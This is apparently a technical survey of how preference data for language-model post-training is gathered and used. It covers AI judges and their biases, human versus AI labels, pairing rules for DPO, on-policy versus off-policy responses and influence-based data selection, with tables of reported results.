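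A judge may also prefer responses that resemble its own. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may actually be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes one solution, using questions with checkable answers so that researchers can tell bias from a correct preference. The same paper cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, so choosing a judge from another company may not remove the bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) lists a related problem, "preference leakage", in which a judge favours particular model families.

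The benchmark RM-Bench measures the effect of style in general by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one and varying how elaborately each is written. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that one of their earlier models, a trained reward model rather than a prompted judge, chose the correct answer 89% of the time when style favoured it and only 42% when style favoured the wrong one. Their newer 8-billion-parameter model scored 97% and 87%, so better training data can remove most of the effect.

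Models may favour a different style from the one readers like. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and ranked the answers to each question by votes. When they asked models to write answers that would attract more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among the real answers, emotional and expressive ones tended to get more votes, while those with explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer. Votes measure popularity, not accuracy, and the study had models write answers in this task instead of judging them. Still, an AI judge that favoured the same style would reward thorough explanation more than these readers did.

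### Agreement depends on the task

Norman and colleagues tested judges on matters of preference using MT-Bench, which contains 2,391 human expert comparisons of answers to general questions. For matters of fact, they used JudgeBench, which contains 350 items labelled for objective correctness in subjects such as mathematics and coding.

| Judge | Matches the experts' preference (MT-Bench) | Identifies the correct answer (JudgeBench) |
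|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 83% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 85% | 96% |

Over two years, AI judges improved to near-perfect scores on the test of correctness, but their agreement with experts on preferences hardly changed. The most likely reason is that the experts disagree among themselves, so no judge can match all of them.

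The MT-Bench percentages also leave out pairs that the experts called ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 85% would correspond to a kappa of 0.70 if chance agreement were 50%, but Norman and colleagues report 0.51. The tied pairs probably account for much of the difference, which would mean judges and people disagree partly about when two answers are equally good. When a judge must pick a winner between answers that people consider equally good, its label doesn't reflect a human preference.

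AI labels can be more accurate than those of ordinary annotators on fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a model that searches the web and rates whether a sentence is accurate. Its ratings matched careful reference labels for 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. People recruited online, who could also search, matched them 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. These people had no special skill in fact-checking, so the result provides little evidence about how the model compares with experts.

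AI judges can also agree with people about which model is better but overstate the difference. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared 150 pairs of responses from a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. A majority of four AI judges preferred the trained model's response in 63.3% of pairs, while a majority of three people preferred it in 50.7%.

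### What happens after training

A judge that agrees more often with reference labels does not necessarily produce a better policy. He et al. labelled the same responses with Llama-3.1-70B and with a specialised reward model. Llama scored 84.0 on RewardBench, a test of picking the better response, and the reward model scored 94.3, but the policy trained on Llama's labels scored 1.4 points higher on average. Researchers choosing a judge therefore have to compare the trained policies as well.

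An early large comparison favoured AI labels. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter model on 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback, and averaged the results over six categories of benchmark. Some of their results:

| Dataset | Labels from | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | – | – | 56.8 |
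| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 51.5 |
| AlpacaFarm | People | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, average over separate qualities | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |

These datasets differ in their prompts, responses, size and labellers, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of the labels. Chatbot Arena's low score comes from safety, where the model's score fell from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because the site's volunteers often preferred the more toxic response. The two AlpacaFarm rows are the closest to a controlled comparison, and there the model trained on GPT-4's labels scored 0.7 points higher than the one trained on human labels, but it had twice as many pairs.

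UltraFeedback's gain from scoring qualities separately does not necessarily contradict the finding in *AIR* that detailed guidelines hurt. UltraFeedback averages scores on a few fixed qualities, while the detailed guidelines in *AIR* were checklists that a model wrote for each task.

In a cleaner test, Xu and colleagues trained models with DPO on all-human and all-AI labels for the same two datasets. They then measured how often each model's responses beat the SFT model's, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, the win rate was 60.2% with human labels and 59.2% with GPT-4o's. On the HH-RLHF dialogues, it was 55.7% with human labels and 49.2% with GPT-4o's, so training on the AI labels brought no improvement over the SFT model.

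The summarisation result agrees with the 2024 comparison of RLAIF and RLHF, but the dialogue result does not. HH-RLHF mixes requests for help with attempts to elicit harmful answers. Its annotators followed their own ideas of what was helpful or harmless, which a general prompt may not convey. A 2026 model might also do better than GPT-4o, though the MT-Bench figures suggest it would improve less on preferences than on facts.

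In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (August 2026), Jian, Mou and colleagues tested whether the source of the labels affects how well a model represents people in different countries. They trained five small open models on HH-RLHF with its human labels, and on a cleaned version with GPT labels. They used DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. Each trained model answered 160 questions from the World Values Survey in the role of people from 59 countries, described by traits such as age, income and education. The researchers scored accuracy from 0 to 1 by how closely the model's distribution of answers matched the real one.

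Human labels gave higher accuracy in eight of the ten pairings of model and method, and one pairing was tied. But the differences were small, and the average advantage of human labels over all ten pairings was only 0.005. The largest difference was in the one pairing where GPT labels did better, Llama 2 with GRPO (0.628 against 0.597). In a second survey, covering 20 countries, GPT labels did better in three of the four pairings that involved Llama models. Cleaning the GPT version may also explain part of any difference.

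Preference training did not make most of the models better at simulating survey answers, whoever supplied the labels. This is not very surprising, since labels on the helpfulness and harmlessness of English dialogues contain little information about things such as how much Jordanians trust their neighbours.

### Costs, and dividing the work

The main argument for AI labels is their lower price. Liu and colleagues at Skywork put the cost of a human label at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Norman and colleagues list April 2026 prices of $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens for their 21 judges. If a prompt and its two responses take 2,000 tokens, judging the pair once in each order costs $0.0006 to $0.02. Labelling a million pairs would then cost $600 to $20,000 with an AI judge, compared with $100,000 to $700,000 for one human label each.

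This estimate excludes output tokens, which are few when the judge gives only a verdict but many when it reasons at length. Careful AI labels can be much more expensive. For example, the fact-checking model of Jain and colleagues generated 50 samples per sentence, with web searches.

At these prices, it makes sense to use human labels only where they add something. One approach is to have people label a small sample that the AI judge has also labelled, then estimate the judge's bias from the difference between the two sets of labels. Suppose the judge picks the longer response in 62% of these pairs and people pick it in 54%. Developers can then correct the judge's preference for length by 8 percentage points across the full dataset. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) builds a correction of this general kind into DPO, including for cases where the human-labelled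 and AI-labelled responses come from different sources.

Another approach is to find the pairs that the AI judge probably mislabelled. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. They treated a label as doubtful if the reward model's scores strongly contradicted it, because this meant the label didn't fit the pattern in the rest of the data. They reversed the most extreme of these labels automatically and had people label the next most doubtful pairs. They then trained the next reward model on the human labels, repeated to give them more weight, and on the AI labels that looked most reliable. After several rounds, they used the last reward model to relabel the whole dataset.

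This method gave win rates of 58.1% on HH-RLHF and 62.3% on TL;DR with human labels for 6–7% of the data. Using the same number of human labels on random pairs gave 52.5% and 59.8%. The targeted method also did better than labelling all the data by hand, probably because relabelling removed inconsistencies. Xu and colleagues did not clean the full set of human labels in the same way, so the result doesn't show that a few human labels are better than many.

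People can also label the cases where a judge's confidence is low. Jain and colleagues measured their fact-checker's confidence by the share of its 50 samples that agreed. On the 280 of 1,918 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of human raters 71.3%. Using human ratings for those sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When the raters also saw the model's search results and quotations, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

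Showing raters the model's verdict, reasoning and confidence alongside the search results made them rely on the model too much, including when it was wrong. The search results stopped helping as raters gained practice, so a division of labour that works at the start of a project may need to change later.

People can also steer the judge by example. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which deals with leaks of sensitive information, the judge reads human annotations of two reference responses to a prompt before it scores a new response to the same prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2 uses a similar idea on a much larger scale, to clean 40 million public preference pairs:

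1. People check a small set of pairs. They may use search engines and AI assistants but must make the final judgement themselves.
2. A reward model trains on AI-labelled pairs, and the human-checked ones reveal where it fails.
3. The system retrieves up to eight new pairs similar to each failure, and fewer where the reward model was right but unsure.
4. Several AI judges label the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts, and the system combines their verdicts.
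5. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the process continues without people. It keeps pairs whose labels agree with the reward models and sends many of the others back to the AI judges.

Filtering kept about 26 million pairs. Adding back the other 14 million with their labels reversed raised the best model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the discarded labels were wrong, not just doubtful.

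Liu and colleagues at Skywork tested the parts of this process in its first round. Filtering by AI judges alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for filtering by people. Adding human-checked examples to the judges' prompts gained 0.9 points over plain AI labelling. Many of the public pairs already had AI labels, so labelling them with AI again may have added little.

The human advantage depended on the annotation procedure. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, which is within the 0.6-point variation between the sets of pairs used. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators had AI-written notes on what a good response to each prompt needed, and 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants.

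## Where the responses come from and how they are paired

A preference label gives a model information only about the responses being compared. Before labelling starts, the developer has to choose the prompts, the models that answer them, the number of answers per prompt and which two answers to pair.

### Prompts and candidate responses

Most developers take prompts from public collections, often UltraFeedback's. To test which prompts are most useful, He et al. collected five responses to each from various models and scored them from 0 to 9. Training on prompts whose scores varied little produced a better model than training on those whose scores varied a lot, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The low-variance prompts also beat prompts that two AI models had rated top quality, by 2.2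 points on average.

The proposed explanation is that when different models do about equally well on a prompt, their answers differ in subtler ways, while widely varying scores usually mean that one answer failed obviously. Scores also bunch near the top of the scale, so selecting for low variance may partly select prompts that every model answers well. That can't be the whole explanation, because selecting for low variance still added 1.1 points in a test already limited to pairs of high-scoring responses.

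Candidate responses can come from many models or from one. He et al. used 17 open models, including the one in training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) used 30 models from 12 families to get answers of widely differing quality. The alternative is to sample only the model in training, several times, with enough randomness that the answers differ.

### The highest-lowest rule

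The usual pipeline for on-policy pairs has four steps:

1. Sample n responses to each prompt from the current model. Five is a common number.
2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Take the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
4. Train on the pairs with DPO, and repeat with the new model if desired.

Developers vary the third step. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains a research agent, pairs each of the top two attempts at a task with each of the bottom two, giving about 21,000 pairs. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) also requires the chosen response to be basically correct and the rejected one to have definite flaws, which a score gap alone cannot guarantee. It keeps the four pairs with the widest score gaps for each prompt and uses no response more than twice, so that the model does not overfit to a few texts.

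Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that more samples do not give better pairs, even though the best of 400 responses should be better than the best of five. Suppose a model's answers to the question about South Africa's president have normally distributed rewards, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest and lowest rewards average about 7.2 and 4.8 among five samples, and about 9 and 3 among 400. The table shows this calculation alongside Xiao and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2. The win rates are adjusted for length, and the model scored 23.8% before training.

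| Samples per prompt | Expected reward of the lowest, in the example | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 4.1 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 3.7 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 3.0 | 42.0% |

To find out which end of the pair was at fault, the researchers picked seven responses per prompt: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. These make 21 possible pairings. They trained four models on each, which gave 84 policies. The best results usually came from a chosen response at or near the top and a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean. A follow-up with 400 samples shows the effect of the rejected response when the chosen one is always the highest:

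| Rejected response | Reward in the example | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 3 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 4 | 49.1% |
| One below | 5 | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 6 | 48.2% |
| One above | 7 | 42.3% |
| Two above | 8 | 28.4% |

The exact position seems to matter less than avoiding both extremes, since the three best rows are within a point of each other. Xiao and colleagues also propose a rule that takes less compute, for when there are too few samples to estimate the distribution. It rejects the lowest of five random samples and chooses the highest of all n. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, though for a normal distribution it averages only 1.2 below. The rule still worked, with win rates mostly rising as n went from 5 to 200. The improvement over the standard method is smaller than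 it looks, because the 49.1% is 3.9 points above the researchers' own five-sample run but only 0.9 above the 48.2% that an earlier team had published for the same model and number of samples.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the harm from the lowest-reward response to overfitting. The gap between the highest and lowest rewards keeps growing with n, and they argue that a wide gap saturates the DPO loss and leaves little to learn. But DPO uses only which response won, not the reward model's scores, so a wide gap can saturate the loss only indirectly, by making the two responses easy to tell apart. The highest-lowest pairs did have the lowest training loss, which is consistent with this indirect effect.

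Another possible reason is that the model rarely writes such bad responses. In the example, about one response in 740 has a reward of 3 or less, and one in 44 has a reward of 4 or less. Making these responses even rarer changes almost nothing for users, who benefit more when a rare good response becomes common.

The highest-lowest rule did much better for Melikidze and colleagues, raising the average score on four benchmarks by 0.111 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.046 for random pairs. The two results are compatible because the lowest of 30 normally distributed scores averages two standard deviations below the mean, which is the level Xiao and colleagues recommend. With 30 different models, the lowest response is also more likely to be a typical answer from a weak model than an unusually bad one from a strong model.

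### The case for each source

In on-policy pairs, the model wrote the rejected response itself, so lowering that response's probability corrects a fault the model really has. *CroCo* (2026), which trains multilingual models on their own responses, tested this by training the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM on responses from the 3-billion-parameter Aya. EuroLLM had improved in 10 of 14 settings with its own responses, but with Aya's it gained at most 1.7 points, and its scores often stayed flat or fell slightly. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the responses rather than their quality, but Aya is the smaller model, so quality may have contributed.

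*P$^2$-DPO* (2026) describes an obstacle to learning from responses that the reference model would almost never write. Suppose the reference model gives a response probability e^−200, and training raises the policy's probability to e^−160. With β = 0.1, that increase alone widens the margin by 4, and the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.02. The policy then learns very little from the pair, even though it will still almost never write the response. *P$^2$-DPO* calls learning these responses mathematically impossible, but this is strictly true only when the reference probability is zero.

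On-policy data also improve as the model does. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses training in rounds, where each new policy generates the responses for the next round. If the first batch is large enough, training on it moves the policy closer to the ideal one. Its new responses are then more like the ideal policy's, so labels on them are more informative. For a simplified class of policies, the researchers prove that the number of labels needed to overcome a poor starting model grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. If all the responses come from the starting model, the number grows with 1/ε², which is far faster.

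They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. The model improved steadily over five rounds with new responses, whereas five passes over the first round's pairs brought no improvement after the first pass and some decline. The model trained in rounds was trained on five times as many different pairs, so part of its advantage may come from more data rather than fresher data. The theory does not support using only on-policy data either. In the same simplified setting, adding responses from a sampler designed to cover the full range of possible responses reaches the target in two rounds, however poor the starting model.

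Off-policy data can contain responses that the model would not generate. If a model never names Cyril Ramaphosa, sampling from it will never produce a pair in which the correct answer wins, but adding GPT-4's answer will. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) therefore describes on-policy preference training as mainly reshaping what a model already does.

The quality of these outside responses matters because DPO compares a response only with those it is paired with. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove for an idealised model that a DPO step raises a response's probability if it is preferred more often than the policy predicts. At the first step the policy predicts 50% for every pair, so even a poor response becomes more probable if it is paired with worse ones. They recommend adding good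 responses from elsewhere and training in several rounds. In their experiment, training on a single pair also raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one, so a good response need not appear word for word in the data.

### When on-policy data win

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared the two sources directly. Their off-policy pairs used UltraFeedback's existing responses, and their on-policy pairs used new responses to the same prompts from the model being trained. They labelled both sets with the same preference model, PairRM, to keep the standard consistent. They then trained each model with two rounds of DPO, using every combination of the two sources. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

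| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
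| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Llama-3, which had already been through extensive post-training at Meta, always gained more from its own (on-policy) responses. Zephyr, which had only been through SFT here, did best when trained on off-policy data first and on-policy data second. The other three models always did better with off-policy data, but most of those differences are only a point or two, which could easily be noise on a benchmark of 805 questions.

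Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages of alignment. In "preference injection", the model has not yet learned what good responses look like, so sampling from it rarely produces any, and it benefits most from diverse examples. In "preference fine-tuning", the model can already write good responses and benefits most from high-quality examples.

One experiment tested whether quality and diversity explain the benefit of on-policy data by training Zephyr on Llama-3's responses, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less diverse. In the first round of training, Llama-3's responses added 5.4 points and UltraFeedback's added 12.7. After a first round on UltraFeedback, Llama-3's responses added 8.6 points, while a second round on UltraFeedback added only 3.0. Zephyr's own responses added 12.5 points in that second round, so quality and diversity do not account for all of the benefit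 of on-policy data.

The researchers also propose a test for choosing training data. For each prompt, a preference model compares two of the policy's responses with two off-policy ones. If the policy's responses win most comparisons, the developer should train on those, and otherwise on the off-policy ones. Llama-3's responses won 62% of the time at the start, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. The test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases across the five models. It failed for Zephyr after an on-policy round, when the model's own responses won 58% of comparisons but off-policy data still helped more.

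The result depends on the off-policy responses and preference model the developer uses, so the same model can be in different stages relative to different datasets. A simpler reading of the evidence is that developers should usually train on whichever source has the better responses.

Combining on-policy and off-policy responses can work better than using either alone. He et al. trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT on pairs that each contained one of its own responses and one from another model. The average score was 1.4 points higher than with purely off-policy pairs and 2.6 points higher than with purely on-policy pairs. But each source has to supply some of the chosen responses and some of the rejected ones. When every chosen response was on-policy and every rejected one off-policy, the average over three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 23.4. With the roles reversed, it fell to 15.9, below the 16.9 the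 model scored before preference training.

He and colleagues suspect that the model learns a shortcut in such cases, because it can lower the loss by recognising its own style without learning anything about quality. In the reversed case, the shortcut would be to make everything it writes less likely. Developers run this risk if they always treat a stronger model's answer as chosen and their own model's as rejected.

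### The separate effects in the AIR study

The *AIR* study's main purpose was to measure how much annotation, prompts and response pairs each contribute. He and colleagues started with an ordinary set of 14,000 pairs and improved one thing at a time, keeping the number of pairs and the training settings the same. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

| Change, added to those above it | Average score | Gain |
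|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 | – |
| Ordinary pairs, labelled side by side | 40.37 | 6.34 |
| Annotation: score each response separately | 42.15 | 1.78 |
| Pairs: moderate score gap | 42.60 | 0.45 |
| Pairs: high-scoring responses | 43.96 | 1.36 |
| Pairs: one on-policy and one off-policy response | 44.61 | 0.65 |
| Prompts: low variance in scores | 45.68 | 1.07 |

The choice of pairs added 2.46 points in total, more than annotation or prompts did. All the changes together added 5.31 points, nearly as much as training on ordinary pairs had added. Each gain depends on the changes made before it, so a different order could give different figures. A gain as small as 0.45 points may be noise.

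Comparing good and bad choices directly gives much larger differences than the stepwise gains, which are smaller because ordinary data already contain many good pairs. Pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 out of 9 beat pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points, with the score gaps between responses held similar. Pairs with score gaps of 2 or 3 beat those with gaps of 1 by 1.29 points and those with gaps of 4 or more by 5.42 points. Other researchers disagree about whether high scores or wide gaps matter more.

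### Selecting pairs for a particular model

Filtering by score gap can discard a lot of data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that in about half of UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs, the two scores differ by less than one point. It trains on these pairs with an SFT loss and uses DPO only for the clearer ones. This makes sense if both responses are good, since imitating one does little harm, while making the other less likely might do some.

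Developers can also select pairs before labelling them. In the system that Melikidze and colleagues built, a reward model predicts a score and its uncertainty for each of the 30 responses to a prompt. The system picks two responses, an AI judge compares them, and the reward model trains on the result before the next batch. The best selection rules paired a response that might be very good with one that might be very bad. A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way was better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs. Rules designed to find the best response did worse than random selection, because they often paired two strong responses. Choosing pairs this way reduces only the number of labels needed, since each prompt still needs 30 responses.

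The same experiments show that good pairs for DPO can be poor ones for a reward model. Always preferring a large Qwen model's answer to a small one's, without using a judge, gave the largest average gain for policies, 0.137. But reward models trained on those pairs gained only 0.100 on a standard test, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. A reward model has to score many kinds of response, and these pairs contain responses from only two models.

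All these methods use the text or its scores to decide whether a pair is good. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, instead measure what a pair does to the model in training. The obvious way is to train with and without the pair and compare the loss on held-out pairs, but that takes a separate training run for every pair. They therefore use an approximation. A training step on pair d changes the model's weights by −η∇ℓ(d), where ℓ(d) is the loss on that pair and η is the step size. If L is the average loss on the held-out pairs, the step changes L by approximately

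−η ∇L · ∇ℓ(d).

The dot product ∇L · ∇ℓ(d) is the pair's influence. It is positive if learning from the pair improves the model's performance on the held-out pairs, and negative if it worsens it.

Both gradients depend on the model's current weights, so the same pair can influence two models differently. For example, a model that still answers "Jacob Zuma" can learn the right name from the two answers about South Africa's president. But if a model already gives the right name, it has little left to learn from them except that the chosen answer is longer and more cautious. The pair's influence on that model could be negative if people preferred short, direct answers in the held-out pairs.

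Zhang and colleagues sorted 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. Only the middle third brought steady improvement on 300 test pairs. With the lowest third, the test loss rose. With the highest, it fell and then rose again, as the model widened the margin on some pairs at the expense of many others. The highest third probably did worse than the middle because the held-out labels are imperfect, so a pair that matches them extremely well may be matching their flaws.

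Computing influence for those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a 1-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues replaced influence with two quantities that take five minutes in total to compute. One is how much lower the pair's loss is under a copy of the model trained on the held-out pairs. The other is the pair's DPO margin under the current model. They keep the pairs in the middle range on both and retrain the model on them. In a test with a 410-million-parameter model, this worked about as well as using exact influence.

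Training on the 64% of UltraFeedback's training pairs that the method selected raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against its SFT version from 77.6% to 84.0%, and Qwen3-8B's from 61.4% to 67.3%. Training on a random 64% gave win rates of 74.8% and 61.5%, respectively. The selected sets overlapped more between models of the same family than between families, as one would expect if a pair's value depends on the model.

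But much of a pair's value seems to be shared across models. Selecting pairs with an external reward model, whose scores don't depend on the model being trained, achieved 80% of the method's improvement over training on the full data for Llama and 47% for Qwen. Most of the discarded pairs weren't harmful either. Models trained only on the discarded pairs still beat their SFT versions in five of six tests, though by smaller margins than models trained on the full data.

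## Whether response quality or the gap between responses matters more

In 2025, two research groups trained the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on preference pairs and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen responses matters most and that the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses has only a small effect. Geng, Ivison and colleagues, in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, concluded that a gap between two weak responses can be enough to improve a stronger model. If the quality of the chosen responses matters most, developers need the best responses they can get, but if the gap is enough, two small models may supply all the data.

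### What the DPO loss rewards

Pan and colleagues work out which policy minimises the DPO loss without assuming that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let π⁺(y|x) be the share of chosen responses to prompt x that are y, and π⁻(y|x) the share of rejected ones. Their result is

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [ π⁺(y|x) / π⁻(y|x) ]^(1/β).

The derivation is short if each chosen response is independent of the rejected response beside it. Take any two responses, a and b. Pairs in which a beats b occur at the rate π⁺(a)π⁻(b), and pairs in which b beats a occur at the rate π⁺(b)π⁻(a). A logistic loss is lowest when the margin equals the logarithm of the ratio between these rates, which is

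log[ π⁺(a)/π⁻(a) ] − log[ π⁺(b)/π⁻(b) ].

In DPO, the margin is β log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − β log[π(b)/π_ref(b)]. Setting the two expressions equal for every a and b gives the formula, which has the same form as the RLHF solution, with log(π⁺/π⁻) in place of the reward. DPO therefore favours whatever is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, including features unrelated to quality.

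If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π_ref and π⁻ cancel. The trained policy then reproduces the distribution of chosen responses, so it can't be better than they are. The formula also gives a reason the rejected responses may matter less. If two sets of rejected responses differ only in texts that are rare among the chosen responses, they lead to similar policies, because those texts become improbable either way.

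Pan and colleagues also analyse a version of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy keeps generating new rejected ones. When β is small, every pair has a weight of about one half, and each step pushes down the probability of the policy's own responses. Averaged over those responses, the pushes cancel exactly because the probabilities must add up to 1. The remaining update is close to SFT on the chosen responses with a KL penalty. In a test with UltraFeedback prompts, this version of DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7% to 37.6%, and SFT on the same chosen responses raised it to 35.8%.

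### Varying one response at a time

For their main experiments, Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They held one response in each preference pair fixed, varied the other, and trained with β = 0.1. The table gives the results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. The last column gives the average score on four benchmarks, which cover school mathematics, general knowledge, following precise instructions and truthfulness.

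| Chosen | Rejected | Average score of the chosen | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | Other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best | Worst | −0.9 | 7.6 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best | Low | −0.9 | 4.0 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Medium | −0.9 | 3.3 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | High | −0.9 | 2.3 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High | Worst | −3.2 | 5.3 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium | Worst | −4.2 | 4.4 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
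| Low | Worst | −4.9 | 3.6 | 25.8 | 68.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the quality of the chosen response matters much more than the gap between responses. Improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. Pairs of good responses with a gap of 2.3 also worked much better than pairs of poor responses with a gap of 3.6.

On the other benchmarks, the two effects were closer in size. Varying the chosen response moved the average score by 2.9 points, and varying the rejected one moved it by 2.1. Pairing a high-quality response with the worst one even worked better than pairing the best response with a high-quality one, although the chosen response was worse. On a smaller set of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant, however, varying the rejected response made almost no difference to this average, while varying the chosen one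 moved it by 2.4 points.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 in another dataset added 0.8. When they instead raised the average score of the chosen responses by 2.2 and kept the gap almost constant, the win rate rose by 8.7 points. This is their best evidence that the quality of the chosen responses matters, though it again comes mainly from AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge picks the better answer.

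### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues propose that a model can learn from the difference, or delta, between two responses even if neither is as good as what it already writes. They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings when a prompt asked for bold sections.

| Training | Bold sections per response |
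|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three sections made it write fewer sections, but training it to prefer three sections to two made it write far more, and it turned nearly every word into a heading. The model had learned from the preference pairs that more sections were better, but not when to stop adding them. This is harmless when more of a quality is always better, as with correctness, but that is true of few features of a text.

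The gains were much smaller when the researchers tested general ability. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised its average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and training with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2.

The larger test used Tülu-3-8B-SFT and the prompts from Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe. That recipe collects responses from models as large as 72 billion parameters and uses GPT-4o to score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used Qwen 2.5 3B to write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one, with no judge.

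| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several models | 63.0 |

The difference between 63.4 and 63.0 is too small to matter, especially since both teams reported the best of several random seeds. A tie is still remarkable for data that took only about 6% as much computation to generate as the original. GPT-4o rated the original chosen responses 4.44 out of 5 on average and those from Qwen 3B only 3.98.

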